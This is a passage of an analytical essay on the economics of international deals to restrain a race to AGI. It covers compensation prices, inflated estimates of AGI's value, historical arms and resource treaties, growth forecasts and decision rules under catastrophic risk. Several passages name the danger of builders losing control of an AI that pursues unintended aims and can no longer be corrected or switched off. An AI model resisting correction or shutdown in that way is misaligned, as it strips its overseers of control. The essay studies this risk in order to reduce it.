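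Copying is a more serious obstacle, and Forethought is unsure whether a leading country could overcome it. Foreign engineers can take apart a chip or a robot. If a company sells access to a model, others can train their own models on its answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training techniques. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. The country would then be poorer in the short run, in exchange for a larger share of a smaller total.

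Teece's complementary assets matter here too, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI would be worth most if it worked with them. Forethought imagines German workers following an American AI's instructions to build better robots in German factories. The German firms might keep most of the gains if several AI companies competed for the work, but a single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of them. In both cases, the robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation that they built.

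A leader would therefore have to want dominance more than income, and be organised enough to pursue it. Forethought suggests two ways this could happen. A small group might seize power in the leading country, or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their current controls on chip exports. Members of such a bloc would have to worry about the precedent, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

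Control of computing power is the part of this plan already under way. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it shows how a lagging country could have models nearly as good as the leader's and run far fewer copies. If AI does the research, the number of copies may matter as much as the quality of the model.

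A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was far ahead could claim most of the rest before others got into space. If each country could only claim energy in proportion to its economy, the leader wouldn't become any more dominant, but the others couldn't catch up once technology had reached its limits.

### How large a lead would bring dominance?

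The economic route is slow enough for rivals to notice and react, but a military route might be quicker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe several ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Better intelligence might reveal where a rival keeps its submarines and missiles, and fast autonomous weapons might disable them, or the command system behind them, before the rival could retaliate. A state that could do this would have a decisive strategic advantage even if its economy were no larger than before. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government.

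Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough. Dominance may require a wide gap in AI levels, such as level 30 against level 15, in which case reaching AGI a few months before a rival would not secure it. They find this at least as plausible as what people who want to race seem to imagine, which is a particular level at which AI defeats anyone even one level below.

A gap that wide could be hard to open. As a developer reaches the limits of what more computing power and data can do, each further advance takes more resources, while rivals can learn from its models or steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Only the highest level would keep out a determined major power. A state that feared defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them. Even a developer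 with superior AI would need large numbers of physical weapons, so slow progress in robotics would delay any attempt at conquest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute a similar view to Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance.

One reply to the idea of a sudden leap through automated research is that the faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it, and a state that has lost control of its AI would not gain dominance. This risk makes racing less attractive, but it won't reassure a rival, which would also suffer from the loss of control.

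Some of the other points are also weaker than they look. A stolen model is of limited use to a state without the chips to run it at scale. Sabotage prevents dominance only if the threatened state acts in time, and it could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their considerations is conclusive and that AI might help developers improve their security.

They summarise the argument in a table of payoffs. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, the other gets 0. They lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 to reflect the doubts about dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A state that was even slightly unsure whether its rival would hold back would therefore race. To change that, the lone racer's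 payoff would have to fall below 3, or the state would need some other reason to believe its rival would hold back.

### What an abstaining state would lose

To see how the spread of gains changes the price of restraint in the running example, suppose that the winner keeps a fraction m of the 9,900 and the rest spreads over both economies in proportion to their present incomes. The laggard then gets a quarter of the rest, whoever wins. As before, the laggard's chance of winning is 10% and the leader's is 50%, or 60% if the laggard alone abstains.

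In a single-builder deal, the laggard still gets its quarter of what spreads. It gives up only its chance of the winner's special portion, so by expected value it asks for

0.1 × m × 9,900.

If every country holds back, there are no AGI gains to spread, so the laggard also loses what it would have received if the leader had won. The table gives the price for a laggard that maximizes expected value and for one with a γ of 2.

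| Fraction the winner keeps | Single builder, expected value | Universal restraint, expected value | Single builder, γ = 2 | Universal restraint, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 990 | 990 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 495 | 1,238 | 1.5 | 128 |
| 20% | 198 | 1,386 | 0.6 | 134 |
| 2.2% | 22 | 1,474 | 0.1 | 136 |

If the winner keeps only the share of the gains that Nordhaus's innovators kept, the laggard's price in a single-builder deal falls from 990 to 22. The leader would also pay no more than 22, plus whatever it saves by not racing, because taking over the laggard's chance of winning brings it only the same small share. The two states would then have little income to bargain over.

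Universal restraint becomes more expensive because the laggard gives up a good chance that someone's AGI will make it rich. The increase is especially large when γ is 2, where the price rises from 11 to 136, more than the laggard's present income. These prices are for giving up the gains permanently. A ten-year pause would only delay them, so its price would be lower.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. This is compatible with the table because when the loser also benefits, each state has less to fear from a rival that breaks the agreement, even though both give up more while it lasts.

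The table leaves out power, which could change the fraction m. In a competitive market, AGI would spread because several companies would want to sell it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop the sales, or let other countries buy AGI only on its own terms. A laggard that expected this would put m close to 100% in a single-builder deal, and would also want compensation for being dominated. For a state that fears domination as much as losing half its income, the compensation it required could then be infinite.

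Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the laggard has less to fear because it could copy the leader, steal from it or catch up later. But a laggard that has promised not to develop AI beyond an agreed level can't rely on catching up, so the deal would remove part of its protection. Forethought argues that much depends on whether the leader's government chooses to block the spread of its technology. Beijing can already look for signs of that choice in American export policy, including November's tighter chip controls.

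## How should negotiators treat claims of enormous payoffs?

The prices so far are calculated as if each state's estimate of the AGI prize, V, were accurate. In a negotiation, the other side would have to decide how much of that estimate to believe. A state that wants a large payment has a reason to exaggerate. But even an honest estimate is likely to be too high if it enters the negotiation because it was higher than the others.

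### Why the highest estimate tends to disappoint

When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it usually turns out to be worth less than the estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest one tends to be too high.

Their illustration, which the reference page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With ten worthless options, the expected disappointment would be 1.54.

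A government may select its estimate of V in the same way, by listening to the adviser who expects the most from AGI. Across countries, the state that demands the most for restraint is probably one whose forecasts were too high. The problem is worse because AGI forecasts can be wrong by large factors. If the standard deviation of the error is a factor of ten, the highest of three honest estimates is typically about seven times too high. A payer that looks for the lowest forecast will probably choose one that is too low.

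Smith and Winkler also found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. This result still held in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced some faulty simulation figures. If AGI really is worth far more than anything else a government could pursue, it would rank first without any errors in its favor. That doesn't help a government choose between forecasts of AGI's value, because they are all estimates of the same true value.

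### Shrinking a hundredfold claim

The usual correction is to combine the estimate with a prior, meaning what a careful person would have believed without the estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method treats the options as members of a group and pulls each estimate towards the group's average, more strongly when the estimate is less reliable.

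Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning to estimates of how much good a donation does. According to a reader's summary, *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates*, Karnofsky considers any approach flawed if it relies only on rough estimates of expected value and doesn't prefer well-grounded ones to shaky ones. Karnofsky also used the argument against Pascal's mugging. Suppose the prior is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the typical error in a claim is as large as the claim. A claim of X is then worth X / (1 + X²), which falls as claims get larger, from 0.5 for a claim of 1 to about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100.

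That result depends on a prior that almost rules out enormous values, which would be hard to justify for AGI. A fairer method is to work with factors instead of amounts. The adjusted best guess is then

prior guess × (claim / prior guess)^w, with w = s² / (s² + e²).

Here s is the spread of the prior, e is the typical error in the claim, and w is the weight the claim deserves. Both s and e are measured on a logarithmic scale.

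Suppose the laggard in the running example says that winning would multiply its income by 100. The payer's best guess had been a factor of 4, which is what 30 years of growth at 4.7% would produce. The payer also thought there was about a two-in-three chance that the true factor was within a factor of 4 of that guess, or between 1 and 16. If claims like the laggard's are typically off by a factor of 4 as well, the payer should give the claim and its prior guess equal weight. Its new best guess is then 20, five times the prior guess and a fifth of the claim.

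The table gives the price of restraint for other levels of reliability, with the laggard's chance of winning still at 10%.

| Typical error in the claim | Weight on the claim | Best guess | Average | Price, expected value | Price, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 100 | 990 | 11.0 |
| Factor of 2 | 80% | 53 | 64 | 627 | 10.8 |
| Factor of 4 | 50% | 20 | 32 | 313 | 10.1 |
| Factor of 16 | 20% | 7.6 | 16 | 154 | 7.7 |

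The average is higher than the best guess because an outcome five times the best guess raises the average much more than an outcome one fifth of the best guess lowers it. If V is overestimated by a factor of 4, correcting it cuts the expected-value price by more than two thirds. The correction hardly changes the price for a state with a γ of 2, so negotiators would gain little by arguing with such a state about V.

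Uncertainty can also raise the price. Suppose the payer had started with the same best guess but a much wider prior, with a spread of a factor of 16. If the claim's typical error were a factor of 4, it would get a weight of 80%. The best guess would then be 53, but the average would be 113 and the price 1,123, which is more than the price if everyone knew the claim was exactly right. And if a state believes the average gain is infinite, shrinkage can't refute that belief as long as there is any chance that the new estimate is worthless.

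One published forecast shrank similarly when adjusted for unreliable performance. Analysts at Anthropic estimated from usage of the company's Claude models that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. According to *AI Economics* (2026), the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points when they accounted for the tasks Claude fails at and the new bottlenecks automation creates.

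### Three negotiations over prizes that never arrived

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to produce a shield against Soviet missiles, partly in space. At a meeting with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. The two also discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev wanted the United States to keep SDI testing in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and offered to share the shield instead. Gorbachev didn't believe him, pointing out that the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment. The meeting ended without an agreement.

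The next year, an American Physical Society panel reported that scientists would need at least another decade of research to judge whether the most ambitious weapons, lasers and particle beams, could work. Gorbachev's limit might therefore have done the programme little harm. He dropped the link between SDI and medium-range missiles in February 1987, and a treaty abolishing those missiles followed in December. The United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI by 1993, when it ended the programme without having built a shield. Some of Reagan's supporters argue that fear of SDI helped produce the Soviet concessions. If they are right, the exaggerated prize helped in bargaining, though it also hindered a larger deal.

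Expectations about the deep seabed shaped a treaty more directly. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that metal-rich nodules on the Pacific floor held enough copper for 6,000 years and enough nickel for 150,000. He thought an international agency could be earning about $6 billion a year from the seabed by 1975. The CIA added to the excitement in 1974 by using nodule mining as the cover story for a ship that was raising a sunken Soviet submarine.

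The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created an authority to control seabed mining and an international mining company, the Enterprise. It required private miners to hand over half of each area they surveyed, sell their technology to the Enterprise and pay $1 million a year before producing anything. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out. Metal prices fell, and nobody started commercial mining. In 1994, before the convention came into force, governments revised the rules. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the annual fee, and put off setting the size of future payments until mining was closer. Most industrial countries then joined, though the United States still has not. Thirty years later, commercial mining of the international seabed had not begun.

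The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest parallel to a deal over AGI, because under it most states would give up a technology that a few others would keep. American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas. Countries such as Brazil and India did not want to lose these benefits. Under Article V, the nuclear powers therefore promised to provide peaceful explosions to the states that gave up the technology, at a low price that excluded research costs.

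The United States carried out 27 such tests between 1961 and 1973. The gas they released was slightly radioactive, and no utility would sell it. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred peaceful explosions before it stopped in 1988, but no country ever received one under Article V. India never joined the treaty, and called its first nuclear test in 1974 a peaceful explosion. The promise turned out to be worthless to the states that did join, but so did the peaceful use they had given up. Unlike the seabed rules, Article V needed no renegotiation when the forecast behind it proved wrong, because it had not required anyone to pay in advance.

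### How much growth will AI bring?

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ far more than forecasts for most technologies. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known low estimate of how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplied the portion of the economy's tasks that AI could affect by the portion of those worth automating, the average cost saving and labour's share of the value. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

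| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Portion of these worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three. Two governments could disagree about V by a factor of ten for the same reason, even if each found all of the other's assumptions fairly reasonable.

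*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute in September, covers a wider range. In its three scenarios, AI makes American GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing 15% a year by then. Korinek, Jones and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

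Most economists expect much less than the extreme scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expected growth of only about 4%.

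The main reason for caution is that scarce tasks, or weak links, may hold back the rest, as Jones expects. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* According to a critic's essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their model puts output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in their fastest scenario, but predicts that earlier automation will bring it to at least 30% by then.

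In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), two economists who are very optimistic about AI's abilities still think 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending most of their money on what machines produce.
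- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to make it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

If each of the five had an 80% chance and they were independent, all five would happen about a third of the time. But the last may not be necessary. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% even though faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030.

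Models of explosive growth give research a much larger role. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies two feedback loops: better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where the equations give infinite output. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out some of this feedback and probably understate the effect of research. Korinek worked on both papers. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone could raise growth dramatically if machines could build more machines.

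The next table relates these forecasts to the running example, in which winning multiplies income by 100. It assumes that each growth rate stays constant.

| Growth per year | Source of the figure | Size after 15 years (now = 1) | Years to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07% | Acemoglu's gain added to 2% growth | 1.4 | 225 |
| 2.5% | Median forecast in Karger and colleagues | 1.4 | 186 |
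| 4.5% | Middle of Moll and Imas's baseline | 1.9 | 105 |
| 15% | Extreme scenario for 2030 in Korinek and colleagues | 8.1 | 33 |
| 30% | *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, for 2040 | 51 | 18 |
| 100% | An Anthropic researcher's prediction of "economic doublings" in the 2030s | 33,000 | 7 |

A hundredfold gain within a generation therefore requires decades of growth at the extreme end of the forecasts. These rates also describe AI's effect on a whole economy, regardless of who builds the technology. The extra gain from being first would be smaller unless the winner kept the technology to itself.

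### What recent progress changes

Acemoglu's estimate implies AI will affect only about 4.6% of tasks within a decade. In a Fortune (2024) article, he conceded that the estimate would be too low if models made tremendous progress within a few years, or if AI revolutionised science. Both now look much more likely. Moll and Imas say the predicted explosion in capabilities is already happening, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

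The other half of Acemoglu's argument, that businesses will be slow to use AI profitably, has held up better. The figures Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026 imply that AI helps with only about 1.4% of all work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far. In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a gain of only about 0.55% over the next decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). But even the modest scenario in Korinek and colleagues reaches a 0.7% gain by 2030, about what Acemoglu originally estimated for a whole decade. A payer shouldn't use the lowest estimates as its prior merely because the gains haven't appeared in the statistics yet.

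The failures of SDI, seabed mining and peaceful nuclear explosions are also weak evidence that AGI will disappoint, because they are well-known examples of overstatement only because they failed. There are examples of the opposite error too. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", twelve years before the first atomic bombs. The failed projects never found a paying customer for what they promised, while people and companies already pay for AI and use it more each year.

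Even a poor record would not make a claim worthless. If only one in ten claims of a hundredfold gain came true and the other nine yielded nothing, the laggard could still ask for 99, almost its entire income.

### Agreeing without settling the argument

Governments that disagree about V can make the terms depend on what happens. Moll and Imas have done this with their own forecast by betting that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Both sides can be pleased with such a bet because they expect different outcomes.

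The same method can make a single-builder deal possible in the running example. Suppose the laggard is sure that AGI would add 9,900 to the winner's income, while the leader thinks there is only a 5% chance of that and otherwise expects a gain of 900. The leader's average estimate of the gain is 1,350. It values taking over the laggard's 10% chance of winning at 135, and avoiding a race saves it another 200, so it will pay at most 335. The laggard wants 990, so no fixed payment satisfies both.

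The leader could instead promise 1,650 after a win, as before, but only if its income then exceeds 5,000. The laggard still values this promise at 990, while the leader expects it to cost only about 50 because it doubts that its income will ever get that high. This works better the more the two sides disagree, as long as each believes its own forecast. A laggard that is bluffing about V should prefer cash, so offering a choice between a small fixed payment and a large conditional one could help expose the bluff.

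A conditional payment needs to depend on a measure that the payer can't easily change. When Argentina restructured its debts in 2005, it gave creditors securities that paid out only after years of strong growth. Investors placed little value on these securities at first, but they went on to pay billions of dollars. For 2013, Argentina changed how it calculated GDP, reported growth slightly below the level that would have triggered a payment, and paid nothing. In 2023, a London court ordered it to pay about €1.3 billion. A court would have less power over a state that had just built AGI, so the deal should name the data, the method and an outside body to check them before anyone knows who will owe money.

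GDP is also an incomplete measure of the payoff. Moll and Imas point out that it may miss some of the benefits of AI. It also reveals little about military power and doesn't separate AI from other causes of growth. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in American productivity probably began for reasons that predate generative AI. A payment linked to total growth above an agreed level would avoid arguments about causes, but the payer might then owe money for an ordinary boom.

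Tests of AI's abilities would give earlier warning than GDP, but they wouldn't settle a disagreement about V. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it will arrive. Two governments could therefore agree that a system had passed a test and still disagree about its value. It makes more sense to use test results to decide when limits on development should tighten, and economic results to decide how much to pay. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all of the difference appears after 2027, so an economic review that year would reveal little, while one in 2030 could distinguish a gain of 1.6% from one of 32%.

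If nobody builds AGI, nobody finds out what it would have been worth, so a payment that depends on its value never comes due. The parties can still limit how long the deal lasts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. In the running example, a state that discounts future income by 5% a year would lose about 214 from a five-year delay, compared with 990 from giving up its chance forever, assuming the delay didn't change its chance of winning. The parties would have to bargain again when the pause ended, perhaps with better evidence about the prize and different chances of winning it.

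## How should a government choose when both gains and losses could be extreme?

Even if governments agreed on the size of the prize, they would still need to account for the possible losses. Whoever builds AGI could lose control of it, meaning that the system pursues aims its builders didn't intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. That would harm the winner as much as the loser. In the running example, a 10% chance of ending up with nothing cuts the price of restraint only from 990 to 881, because the state has an income of just 100 to lose. If the loss can be extreme too, the price can fall much further, and a state may accept restraint without any payment.

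### How a possible disaster can dominate the decision

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much a society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. The answer depends heavily on the worst outcomes, because an extra unit is worth most to people who have almost nothing.

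If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve and everyone knows how wide the curve is, the answer is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited record. Allowing for errors in that estimate makes the tails fatter, and the answer becomes infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. The probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit to the survivors rises exponentially, so the worst cases always win. More data doesn't change this, however much there is, because extreme disasters are too rare for anyone to learn their probabilities from experience. (Weitzman calls a tail fat if its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially, which is a looser definition than the one used here.)

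A floor under consumption makes the answer finite again. Weitzman bases the floor on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of death. With a γ of 2 and a life worth 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the floor is about 0.1%. The answer can still be enormous, and it depends mostly on a number that nobody knows how to estimate.

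Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs unusually strong assumptions. Utility must fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely an impact was. The chance of near-zero consumption must also fall slowly enough. Nordhaus examined economic declines over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found tail exponents of about 4 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst. With an exponent of 3, the expected loss would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

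This record is less reassuring about AGI, because it covers only countries where people survived to compile the statistics, and none of its wars or slumps resembled losing control of machines more capable than people. Nordhaus accepts that other risks might have fatter tails, and lists "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids. But his objection to treating outcomes as infinitely bad still applies. Jones's model, for example, treats human extinction as a finite loss.

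The next table shows how an extreme loss changes the price in the running example. The state still has a 10% chance of raising its income from 100 to 10,000, but now also faces a 1% chance of a catastrophe that restraint would prevent. A negative number means the state would pay that amount for restraint.

| γ | Income after a catastrophe: 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989 | 989 | 989 | 989 |
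| 0.5 | 258 | 258 | 257 | 257 |
| 1 | 55 | 51 | 45 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −47 | −99 | −100 |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit but no lower limit, so the size of the potential gain hardly matters and the severity of the catastrophe can determine the choice. The reverse holds when γ is below 1, and the potential gain determines the choice. Two governments with the same forecasts but different values of γ could therefore take opposite extreme positions, one refusing every payment and the other offering everything it has. Only when γ is exactly 1 (logarithmic utility) can gains and losses both affect utility without limit.

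Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies, and that even an infinite expected loss is no reason to act if the action doesn't reduce it. This matters in a race because a laggard that stops while the leader continues may reduce the danger very little.

### When the average doesn't exist

A state that values outcomes in proportion to their size can face extreme tails on both sides if its scale of losses includes lives as well as income. Its average may then be neither large nor infinite, but undefined. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek showed how this can happen in 2004 with a variation on the St Petersburg game that they called the Pasadena game. A bank again flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes an odd number of flips, n, the bank pays the player 2^n/n dollars. If n is even, the player pays the bank that amount. Multiplying each payoff by its probability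 gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

Added in this order, the terms approach about 0.69. But the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so the total depends on the order. Taking two gains for every loss gives about 1.04, and taking one gain for every four losses gives zero. Reordering the terms can produce any total. The possible outcomes of a race to AGI have no natural order, so an analyst who starts with the hopeful scenarios and one who starts with the disasters could arrive at different prices without either making an arithmetic mistake.

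Ceilings on the gains and losses make the average exist, but even its sign depends on where those ceilings are, and nobody has evidence about that. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of a gain and a 10% chance of a loss, each at least 10,000 and following a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1. If the analyst puts the same ceiling on both, the expected gain and loss cancel out, and the state would accept restraint without compensation. If the ceiling on gains is a thousand times higher than the ceiling on losses, the state would require about 6,900 to accept restraint, and if the ceiling on losses is a thousand times higher, it would pay about 6,900 for restraint.

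If a deal for restraint has even a small chance of breaking down and leading back to the race, the deal's average payoff is undefined too. Some comparisons are still easy. Nover and Hájek point out that adding a dollar to every payoff in the Pasadena game clearly makes it better, though neither version has an average payoff.

### Rules that don't rely on the average

Decision theorists have proposed several other ways to choose. To compare them, suppose that racing yields a gain G with probability p, causes a catastrophe with loss L with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. Restraint brings a payment m and, if everyone keeps the deal, also removes the risk of catastrophe.

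- Expected value: the state accepts if m is at least pG − qL.
- Maximin: the state picks the option with the best worst case. The worst case is −L if it races and m if it doesn't, so it needs no payment and would even pay up to L.
- Minimax regret: the state minimises the largest gap between what it gets and what it could have had. If it abstains, it may miss a gain of G − m. If it races, it may suffer L and miss the payment, a gap of L + m. It accepts if m is at least (G − L)/2.
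- The Hurwicz rule: the state averages the best and worst cases, with a weight h on the best that reflects its optimism. It accepts if m is at least hG − (1 − h)L.
- Risk-weighted utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed: the state gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. If it squares those chances, it accepts when m is at least p²G − (1 − (1 − q)²)L.

The table gives the smallest payment the state would accept when p is 10% and q is 5%. For risk-weighted utility, the calculation assumes the state values money in proportion to its amount.

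| Rule | G = 9,900, L = 100 | G = 9,900, L = 5,000 | G = 9,900, L = 20,000 | G = 99,000, L = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 985 | 740 | None | 9,650 |
| Minimax regret | 4,900 | 2,450 | None | 47,000 |
| Hurwicz, h = 1/4 | 2,400 | None | None | 21,000 |
| Risk-weighted, squared | 89 | None | None | 503 |
| Maximin | None | None | None | None |

A government that follows maximin, choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would need little compensation to accept restraint. But anyone who followed the rule consistently would never cross a road, since the worst case is death. Maximin also favours restraint here only because the deal removes the catastrophe. If a rival might cheat and cause the same disaster, the worst case of restraint is just as bad as that of racing. If the state would also spend its last years under the rival's domination, the worst case of restraint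 is worse, and maximin favours racing.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, as do maximin and the Hurwicz rule. A state using it would ask for the same 2,450 whether its chance of winning was one in a million or 10%, which is hard to defend as a price for giving up that chance. The state's choice can also depend on options it would never take. Suppose the state in the second column is offered 3,000. Its largest regret is 6,900 if it accepts and 8,000 if it races, so it accepts. Then its engineers propose a crash programme that would gain 12,000 if it succeeded and lose 20,000 in a catastrophe. The state rejects the programme, but the largest regret from accepting the 3,000 is now 9,000, which exceeds the 8,000 from racing, so it races instead.

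Nothing determines h in the Hurwicz rule, so a government could justify almost any demand by describing itself as optimistic. The rule gives the same prices as minimax regret in this example when h is one half, and it is maximin when h is zero.

Buchak's approach does use probabilities, and it makes some infinite prices finite. If the income after a win follows the earlier Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1, expected value gives no finite price, but a state that squares its probabilities has a price of about 199. With an exponent of 0.5, that state's price is infinite too. The usual objection is that people who choose this way can be inconsistent over time and may even turn down free information, which would be a serious fault in a government deciding whether to look at the results of a safety test.

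Christian Tarsney has defended a more modest requirement called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of success, and a higher chance of reaching some. This explains why adding a dollar to every outcome improves the Pasadena game. It offers little guidance on restraint, though, because racing gives a better chance of a huge gain and restraint a better chance of avoiding disaster. Neither dominates unless the payment is at least as large as G.

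Tarsney narrows the gap by adding background uncertainty. Someone who is very unsure how well everything else will go should include that uncertainty in both options. The option with the higher expected value then often dominates, unless its advantage rests on very small probabilities. A state would therefore have to count ordinary 10% chances but could ignore the far tail. But this depends on the amount of background uncertainty, and a government that cares mainly about its own income may have far less of it than someone who cares about the whole universe.

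### Does a shared danger stop a race?

In all of these calculations, accepting the deal removes the catastrophe, but under a single-builder deal it would not. If the danger is the same whoever builds AGI, the expected-value price no longer depends on L and returns to pG, while the minimax-regret price rises to G/2.

The loss from a catastrophe, D, cancels out in the same way in Tan's model. Tan then compares two thresholds: how valuable AGI must be before a state would rather deploy it than let its rival do so, and how valuable it must be before deployment is worth the danger at all. Suppose AGI costs 200 to build, has a 90% chance of being safe, and leaves nothing for the loser. A state would deploy it to beat a rival if it were worth more than 222. For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, AGI would have to be worth more than 1,333 if D is 10,000, and more than 111,000 if D is a million.

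Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where each state deploys AGI although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. A larger D raises only the upper threshold, so more danger widens this region instead of deterring anyone. A limited disaster that served as a warning would not help either, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has even more reason to go first. If it thinks its AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%, going first is worth an extra 5% of D. If D is 10,000, that is 500, more than the cost of development, so the state would deploy AGI even if it were otherwise worthless. In a single-builder deal, a laggard that distrusted the leader's safety work would want that much more compensation to step aside.

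Tan considers two remedies. A regulator could make developers post a deposit that they lose if they deploy AGI without a safety certificate. To match the social cost, the deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan admits is impossible for an existential disaster. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize with the loser. With the same numbers and a D of 10,000, closing the region would require giving the loser about 45% of the prize, and that share approaches half as D grows.

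Roussel and colleagues reach a much more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses can still win safely. The table applies their formulas to the case where the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. It compares equal rivals with a pair in which one state has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

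| Cost of losing control (a safe win = 1) | Equal rivals | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
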